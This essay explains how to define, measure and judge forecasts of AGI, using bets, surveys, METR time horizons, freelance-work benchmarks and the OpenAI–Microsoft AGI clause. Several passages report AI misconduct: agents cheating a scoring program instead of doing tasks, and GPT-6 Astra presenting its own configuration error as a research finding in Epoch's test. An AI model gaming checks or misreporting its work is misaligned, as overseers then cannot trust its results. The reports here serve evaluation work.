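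A forecast that requires most of the tasks on a list can still come true if AI fails at one of them, whereas LEAP's "every" allows no exceptions. Brundage wins his bet with Marcus if AI manages at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must succeed at one or more of the three involving books, screenplays and discoveries. Judges are most likely to disagree about those three. For example, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems worth $1 million each, in September 2026. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so somebody will have to decide whether the solution counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

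The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide it. At one point, 54 participants on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

The stakes are also weaker evidence of confidence than they look. Brundage put up $20,000 against $2,000, which would normally make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities.

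The earlier *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* shows how to make the items more exact. One task is to unload a dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time. Another requires Tesla's self-driving system to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. People can agree much more easily on whether a plate is broken than on whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar. But engineers can train a system specifically for the listed tasks, and passing them all would then be weaker evidence of general ability.

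### An economic effect

Some people forecast AI's effects on the economy rather than the AI itself. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one participant proposed betting on whether the average US unemployment rate in 2027 would exceed 8%, as reported by FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database. The rate was 4.0% in 2024. On the forum LessWrong, zeshen lists other thresholds, including a college wage premium below 30% and a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of 0.60.

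Events such as unemployment rising above 8% can be checked against figures that neither side controls, and they are closer to what a labour minister needs to know. But the figures don't show whether AI was the cause. A banking crisis could push unemployment above 8% even if AI had no effect. AI could also transform most jobs while unemployment stayed at 4%, if the people it displaced found other work. The forecaster can add a condition that AI caused the change, but economists might argue about that for years. A government that waits for the effect will also learn of it too late to prepare.

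The opposite extreme is an event defined by inputs, such as a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Sarma and colleagues note that inputs can be comparatively easy to observe and regulate. But they call such thresholds crude because the same amount of computing power can produce very different systems, and companies may design their training to stay just below the threshold.

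### How far the choice moves the date

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when they expected two events. Sarma and colleagues report a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour, meaning that machines could take over every occupation. A year earlier, the median dates had been 2060 and 2164.

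Most of the 69 years between the two dates must come from how the questions made people think. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but that can't be the main reason, because AI Impacts told respondents in both cases to think about what was feasible and to ignore adoption. A forecaster who uses either date should quote the question with it. Elsewhere in their report, Sarma and colleagues give "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" as a second wording for high-level machine intelligence. It comes from an older survey and is a far easier standard than the one behind the 2047 figure.

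In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. AI seems to have done it 28 years earlier than that. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Anyone who had picked this event as the sign of AGI would now have good reason to say that AGI has arrived, even though GDP and employment look much as they did before.

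Here are some median dates for events that people might casually call AGI or a step towards it.

| Event | Forecasters | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | November 2027 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2030 |
| AGI by a forecasting site's criteria | the site's users, early 2026 | about 2033 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
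| LEAP's AGI | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The rows come from different people in different years, so the definitions don't account for the whole spread. The two LEAP rows are a better comparison because the same experts answered both questions in the same survey. The two dates are still twenty years apart.

Experts can still disagree about a forecast after the event is fixed. In LEAP's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. They disagreed about AI rather than the meaning of a word, so evidence can settle the disagreement.

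### "90 percent of the code"

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that within three to six months, AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months, "we may be in a world where" AI writes essentially all of it. The forecast had a percentage and a short deadline, but people still disagree about whether it came true.

The first disagreement is over whose code Amodei meant. Taken literally, "the code" means everyone's code. After the deadline passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. Amodei defended a narrower claim, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of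 companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the prediction, adopted the narrower reading as the charitable one. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei* wasn't sure that reading was charitable, because AI might write a larger share of the code at firms that do routine programming than at a company inventing something new.

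The share of code written by AI also depends on which lines count. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff to estimate that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into a shared code base. The share was probably closer to 90% if you also count scripts that people run once and throw away.

| Reading | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Result |
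|---|---|---|
| Production code, whole industry | 20–25% | missed |
| All code, whole industry | about 40% | missed |
| Merged code, all of Anthropic | about 50% | missed |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | closer to 90% than 50% | arguable |
| Merged code, some teams at Anthropic | about 90% | met |

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, put the share of code written by AI across the company at "pretty much 100%". If that is right, the 90% forecast came true at Anthropic a few months late, and the vaguer twelve-month forecast came true there on time. Cherny was posting on social media about a product he is responsible for, so an audited figure would be better evidence. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blogger who had saved the prediction for a year, hoping to mock it, concluded that Amodei's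 main error was being "too facile". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, still lists the 90% forecast as missed. A strict scorer should agree, because only the most generous readings had come true by the September 2025 deadline.

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much useful work AI was doing, which is presumably what people cared about. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, so its share of the lines can rise much faster than the company's output. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic employees reported that Claude sped them up by only 20 to 40% when it was probably writing most of their merged code. Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, an engineer's productivity would less than double. One reader objected that so small a gain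 would require the quality of merged code to have fallen a long way, and expected productivity to at least quadruple.

A later measure from Anthropic is consistent with Redwood's guess. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal index on which Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's measured model research and development in February 2026, the month after Cherny's "pretty much 100%". By August it led 26%. An AI can write nearly all the code while people still decide what to build, as Amodei said in the original interview. His listeners would have learned more from the result if he had forecast the share of projects that AI would lead, or how much faster engineers would work.

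### "AGI 2027"

Every October, the investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report* with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and grades the previous year's. Under the report's grading rules (2026), each prediction has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". Most of the nine in its latest list, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), at least name an event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents. The last prediction, "AGI 2027", doesn't name an event that would show AGI had arrived.

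Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asked how anyone could grade this prediction, and pointed out that it was the only one of the nine that needed a definition and had none. In the glossary of the previous edition, *2025年人工智能现状报告*, Benaich, Norman and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that AGI had no agreed definition, but used the term for machines that could match "the full range of human cognitive ability across all economically valuable tasks". If that definition still applies, the prediction is very bold, since "all" is stricter than LEAP's 90%. If it doesn't, the report's authors will choose which event counts when they grade the prediction.

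They also have a third grade, "partial", for predictions that were right in direction but failed a specific condition. Half of last year's ten predictions received it. "AGI 2027" has no specific conditions to fail, so almost any impressive year could be enough for a partial. And if the next edition comes out in October as usual, they will be grading a forecast for 2027 with more than two months of the year left.

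A much better candidate from the same list is that a team of AI agents, choosing its own research topics, will do better research on models than a human-led team could with the same time and computing power. This event still needs a named research task and a measure of success, but two people who disagree about the meaning of AGI could agree to watch for it.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

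The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to choosing any event to mark the arrival of AGI. They argue that AGI is not a milestone, because AI will not suddenly transform the world when it reaches a particular level of capability. In their view, the effects depend on how businesses and institutions adopt the technology, which takes decades, as it did with electricity. A government would therefore learn very little about what to do next from an announcement that AGI had arrived. Sarma and colleagues, who disagree with them on some points, also describe AGI as "a family of related concepts" rather than a single threshold.

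This is a good argument against using "AGI" as the event, but a weaker one against choosing an event at all, because the event only has to matter for the decision at hand, not divide history in two. Someone drafting a biosecurity law needs to know when AI can help a novice make a pathogen, which could happen well before AGI on any definition. A ministry planning retraining schemes can watch wages and vacancies, which change later and leave more time to adjust. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that safety measures should follow capability, while labour and education policy can follow economic effects. They report that in policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

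One disagreement remains after the reply, about what would follow the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project thinks the Automated Coder matters because AI that automates its own development could improve very quickly, leaving the rest of the economy little time to adapt. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the Automated Coder could arrive on schedule and years of gradual change could still follow. Checking whether it arrived by 2030 would therefore not show which of them was right.

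The forecaster should state separately what is supposed to follow from the event, and how likely that is if the event happens. Suppose a minister's advisers give the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving before 2031, and a 50% chance of leading to superintelligence within two years if it does. A policy that makes sense only if both happen has a 30% chance of being needed, so the minister should give parliament that figure instead of the 60%.

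## Choosing a benchmark and a pass mark

"AI that can do most remote work" is too broad to observe directly. Forecasters therefore tend to use a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and a pass mark (the score that everyone agrees will count as the event happening). This makes the claim easier to check, but AI might reach the pass mark years before it can do the work, or the benchmark might be useless by the deadline.

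### What a benchmark needs

Most benchmarks are made to compare current models, and they don't last long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark can separate two models only while their scores are somewhere in the middle. Two models that both score 0%, or both score 100%, may still differ a great deal. FrontierMath is already saturated, meaning that scores are close to the maximum. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions. A later model could be far better at mathematics and still score at most 2.4 points higher. A benchmark for a 2030 forecast has to look far too hard today, or its maintainers have to keep adding harder tasks.

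The tasks also have to stay out of models' training data. Otherwise a model can score well from memory, a problem known as contamination. Keeping them secret is hard because anyone who tests a model on a company's servers has to send the tasks there. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that keep no data, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

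A score of 70% means little until skilled people have taken the same test under the same conditions. The score also depends on how many attempts the AI gets. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it scores 50% with one attempt per task, but about 66% if the tester keeps the best of six. A forecaster who hasn't fixed the number of attempts can choose between those scores afterwards. The forecast also needs a spending limit, because a developer can often buy a higher score with more computing time.

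Finally, the benchmark has to relate to the chosen event. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original research on task length, warned in a note for METR (2026) that AI could handle tasks 40 to 100 times as long in software as in work that involves looking at a screen and clicking. A software benchmark would therefore be a poor test of whether AI can do general office work.

### The "weakly general AI" question

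In 2020 Metaculus opened a question about when somebody would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To avoid arguments about the word "general", the question lists four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily.

| Test | What the system must do | How the test has aged |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | pass for a human, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | the contest no longer runs |
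| Winograd schemas | score at least 90% | AI passed this years ago |
| SAT mathematics | reach the 75th percentile of students, using images of the pages and fewer than ten SAT exams in training | easy for AI, but nobody can check the training condition |
| Montezuma's Revenge | explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | developers have little reason to try |

The Loebner Silver Prize was for a chatbot that judges could not tell from a person in a typed conversation. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s Atari game that used to be very difficult for machine-learning systems because players earn almost no points for early progress.

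One "unified" system has to pass all four tests. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, so the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress during the game. But *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a developer could take an existing language model and train it further on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and the game. The result would be a single system that could explain itself but need not be good at anything else.

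The SAT test has become one of the easiest for AI, which now solves open research problems in mathematics. A strict judge could still refuse to pass any current model because of the limit of ten exams in the training data. That limit was sensible in 2020, but developers now train on much of the public internet and don't publish a list of the exams it contains.

People disagreed about which test AI would pass last. A trader in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because the system had to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and had to be "unified". The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest because it was the only one in which judges could adapt their questions to expose the machine. The case for the Turing test now looks stronger. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored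 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, so such a system could probably soon pass a test based on one old Atari game.

The Turing test is no longer a good measure of general ability. To pass, a current AI would have to hide how much it knows and how quickly it writes, and developers train their chatbots to admit that they are AI. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so somebody would also have to organise a similar contest.

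When the prediction market opened, the Metaculus forecast was that a system would meet all the criteria by 18 October 2025, but none had by that date. To settle the question now, a developer would mainly need to build an AI that impersonates a person and find judges to interrogate it, and whether anyone does so has little to do with how capable AI has become.

### How METR measures a time horizon

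METR measures AI against hours of human work, a scale with no obvious ceiling. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), leading models succeeded half the time at tasks that took people about 50 minutes.

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience, on average, in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

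An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for cases in which the AI has cheated the program instead of doing the task. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. Written in one convenient form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, and h and k are two numbers fitted to the model's results. If t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger k means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve gives 80%, which works out at h divided by 4^(1/k).

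METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a k of about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 95% would give roughly four minutes, although METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure very high success rates properly.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an AI can work on its own. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than a person. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. A new hire or a freelancer is a fairer comparison.

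### 50% or 80%

GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings. If later models have the same gap, they will reach any given task length at 80% success about two and a half doublings later than at 50%. The length of that delay depends on how fast time horizons are doubling.

| Doubling time | Basis | Extra wait for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | models from 2019 to 2025, original tasks | about 16 months |
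| 131 days | models since 2023, revised tasks | about 11 months |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | about 9 months |

Even the shortest of these waits can determine whether a forecast for 2030 comes true. If AI reached the chosen task length with a 50% success rate in June 2030, it would reach an 80% success rate at that length around March 2031, after the deadline.

The LEAP experts' median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030. A reader who forgot the percentage might think they had been far too cautious, because METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours at 50% success in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours at 50% by November. If the proportional gap between 50% and 80% were the same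 as GPT-5's, that would be about five hours at 80%.

The required success rate should depend on what the AI is for. If a person can quickly check the result and try again, 50% may be very useful. Some work isn't worth automating below 98%, as Kwa notes, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

Another weakness of METR's 80% figure is that it can go down when a model gets better at some tasks and worse at none. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't move separately. If a model improves on very long tasks that it usually fails, the whole curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". A forecaster who needs an 80% pass mark would do better to count successes directly, for example on tasks that take people between six and twelve hours.

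The benchmark needs a lot of tasks. A measured success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way with 30 tasks, and between five and six points with 200.

### Error bars and revised tasks

METR initially estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

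*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an even wider interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, with a central estimate of 12 hours. If a forecaster had set the pass mark at eight hours, the central estimate would meet it but the lower end of the interval would not, so the forecaster has to specify which one counts. Using the central estimate is reasonable if a false alarm and a missed arrival would be equally bad, but a government about to commit billions might want the lower end to meet the mark.

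The result also depends on which tasks are in the set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) described a revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, taking the total from 170 to 228. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes although the model had not changed, enough to turn a fail into a pass if the pass mark were three hours. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress since 2023 looked faster, and the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131.

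METR considered the new set an improvement, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. But anyone who writes "a METR time horizon of three hours" has to say which version they mean. In a March note, METR (2026) named the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any decision about how to analyse the results.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were less stable. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress at the latest doubling time. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the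 horizons by 28 to 47%.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given amount does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster can still use the time horizon, but should be wary of calling one model twice as capable as another because its horizon is twice as long.

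### Why measurement is getting harder

The title of METR's November 2026 update reports rapid improvement and ends with "and are getting harder to measure". The difficulty had been growing for some time. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set thought to take eight hours or more, and no task was longer than 30 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

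Longer tasks help, and METR has added some, but they are expensive because timing a month-long task takes a month of work from each of several professionals. Kwa also doubts that very long horizons have a clear meaning, since METR's tasks are self-contained and most months-long projects involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone, and METR had no tasks that could distinguish between the two.

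Comparisons with people are also becoming less useful. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans in their tests of coding and optimisation. Once that happens, the time a person needs for a task is a weaker predictor of whether the AI will succeed.

The tasks on which people still do better than AI models tend to be ones that a program can't score. In one of METR's new tests, models had to design evaluations that METR's researchers would want to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Such tests may be closer to what matters for automating research, but their scores depend on somebody's opinion.

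### Testing AI on real work

One alternative is to give AI jobs that somebody has already paid for. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In nearly half of the early failures, the work was below professional standard, and in more than a third it was incomplete.

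In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, so the index still separates leading models well. It may not do so in 2030, because a second rise as large as last year's would take the top score to 80%.

Epoch AI, a research group, has a stricter test based on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Its reviewers hold AI to the standards they apply to employees, and grade each task against a list of requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They still failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

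The missing 35% included some serious errors. When GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other models, it set their text output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, a gap that does not show on Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and scores the two about equally.

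In Epoch's results, the best model met more than four-fifths of the requirements but completed no tasks to standard, so whether it passes depends on which of these the pass mark counts. It also matters which humans the model is compared with. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but neither reached that of an employee.

A result of "none on any task" depends on which tasks are still on the list. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense for a group that wants to know what AI still can't do, but if the maintainers remove each task as AI masters it, the number of passes will stay at zero however good AI becomes. A forecaster who uses such a test has to freeze the list of tasks or keep counting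 the ones AI has already passed.

The test is also small and covers a single organisation, so its results reflect research work at Epoch more than the economy. The Remote Labor Index is broader, but each project comes with a written brief and involves no colleagues. The index is probably the better starting point for a forecast about remote work in general.

### Setting the pass mark

Round pass marks such as 90% are popular, but they may be too easy or impossible to reach. On the Remote Labor Index, the 100% score for humans is an assumption, because the judges compare all other work with the original freelancer's. If a second freelancer did the same projects, the judges might prefer the first one's work on many of them.

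The forecaster can measure human performance by paying a second group of freelancers to redo a sample of the projects. Suppose judges who don't know who made each version accept 60% of the new work as at least as good as the original. Then 60% is the human level, and a pass mark of 90% would demand far more than human performance. The second group needs the same brief, files and tools as the AI, and the forecast should record how these freelancers were chosen and what they were paid.

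Errors in a benchmark can also make a pass mark impossible to reach. If 2% of the tasks have wrong answers in the answer key or broken scoring, no system can reliably reach 99% by solving the tasks correctly. Testing the benchmark on people finds many of these errors before anyone has a stake in the result.

Next, the result has to hold up on fresh tasks. The best ones are projects that clients commission after the developer finishes training the model, since these can't have been in the training data. The score may drop somewhat by chance. If the true success rate is 60%, the scores on 240 old and 200 new projects could easily differ by nine percentage points, so a rule that allows only a two-point drop would reject many genuine successes.

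The last step is to name a replacement in case the benchmark stops working. For the Remote Labor Index, this could be a new sample of freelance projects, chosen in the same way from the same fields. The human test then has to be repeated, because the new projects may be harder. Carrying over the old figure of 60% would repeat the problem with GPT-5's three-hour mark. Running several models on both sets for a few months also helps, because it shows how far the scores differ.

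The rule for switching benchmarks needs care because the successor's difficulty can favour either the sceptic or the forecaster. If AI passes the original benchmark, the event has happened, and nobody can ask for a harder test. A switch is justified only if the benchmark becomes unusable before AI passes it, for example because the maintainers stop running it or somebody leaks the tasks.

Put together, a pass mark for remote freelance work might read:

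> One AI system must complete the projects in the Remote Labor Index, as it stood on 1 December 2026, with one attempt per project and for no more than the original freelancer's fee. Judges who do not know who produced the work must accept the AI's work at least as often as work by a second freelancer given the same brief. The system's score on at least 200 similar projects commissioned after its training ended must be within ten percentage points of its score on the index. If the maintainers close the index or its private projects leak before any system has passed, a new sample of at least 200 projects from the same fields replaces it, and the pass mark becomes the rate at which judges accept second freelancers' work on the new sample.

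Paying people to redo hundreds of projects would be costly, though cheap next to most of the policies that such a forecast might support.

### Training for the test

Publishing a pass mark years in advance gives developers a target, and a company that wants to announce AGI has good reason to aim for it. Developers may be able to reach it without cheating, because they train models on tasks that a program can score, and any benchmark scored that way resembles those tasks. Kwa says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* adds that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could raise its models' time horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

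Fresh tasks protect against memorised answers, but much less against practice on the same type of task. How much this matters depends on what was forecast. If a company trains its AI on freelance projects until it can do the ones that clients commission next year, a forecast that AI will be able to do freelance projects has come true. The same result would be much weaker evidence for a forecast of AGI.

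Some evidence suggests that AI can handle longer tasks on benchmarks than in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the two companies. The task lengths estimated from METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the latest doubling rate. The comparison is rough, because Naam worked out the METR figures from scores on other benchmarks and the companies' tasks are much messier. Practice on benchmark-like tasks may explain only part of the difference.

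A forecaster who wants to make a broad claim can add a second test that developers have had little reason to prepare for. An independent group could draw up a list of occupations now, keep it sealed, and choose three at random after a system has passed the main benchmark. Employers in those fields would then supply recent work and grade the AI by the standards they use for their own staff, as Epoch did. Developers could still prepare by making their AI good at every occupation that might plausibly be on the list, but a system that good would be close to what most people mean by AGI.

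## Naming the judge and the evidence

Even a detailed pass mark leaves some decisions to people. In the remote freelance work example, somebody has to decide which 200 new projects count as "similar" and choose the second freelancers, whose work sets the human level. The forecaster should therefore name a judge before anyone knows who would benefit from each verdict.

The choice of judge can decide whether a forecast counts as correct, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed that the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs one of the benchmarks on which Astra did best, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". If a forecast of AGI by 2026 had named no judge,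 the forecaster could cite Brockman to say it had come true, and a sceptic could cite ARC Prize to dispute that.

### A published score

A forecast that will be judged by a benchmark score also needs to name the test setup, because the same model can score very differently in different setups. Latent Space reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but that was one of two results. ARC Prize ran the model in two "harnesses", the software that passes each game to the model and controls what it can carry forward from one move to the next. In the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. The other harness also used OpenAI's own system for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and Astra's best score there was 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000. If a forecaster had set the pass mark at 90% without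 naming a harness, both sides could claim to have been right.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had earned its score in the standard harness, as The Next Web explains in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. The Next Web admitted making the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

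ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is a good reason to prefer the standard score in a forecast of AGI, but the higher score may be more relevant to a forecast of what a business could do with the product.

A published score also depends on whoever publishes it. ARC Prize certifies results on games that it keeps hidden from developers, and has recruited an outside academic panel to audit the process. The audit is useful because five AI laboratories sponsor the benchmark, but it can't broaden what the score measures. ARC Prize warned from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

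### A declaration by the developer

A developer knows more about its system than anyone else, but it has the most to gain from the verdict. OpenAI and Microsoft spent years trying to write a contract that dealt with this problem.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a contract clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply when billions of dollars depend on it. According to documents The Information described in 2024, the two companies agreed in 2023 to use a financial test instead. AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Profit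 is easier to check, but OpenAI might reach that figure through a successful advertising business without having anything resembling AGI.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to object, so an outside panel made sense. However, the announcement did not name the panel's members or specify its criteria.

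The arrangement lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced the current terms on 27 April. Its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or a panel, so the published terms don't require anyone outside OpenAI to verify a declaration of AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone.

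Brockman's remarks came four months later. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and says AGI has become a marketing term. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans", which differs from the definition in the Charter.

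Under the October 2025 contract, Microsoft would have had money at stake and a strong reason to challenge a premature declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI now risks little by declaring AGI and would gain publicity, so its declaration would be weak evidence that AGI has arrived. A denial would be stronger evidence, and if OpenAI stated in January 2031 that none of its systems met a forecast's criteria, a sceptic could reasonably rely on that. A forecaster can also use a declaration to start the judging, as the October contract did, as long as someone other than OpenAI makes the final decision.
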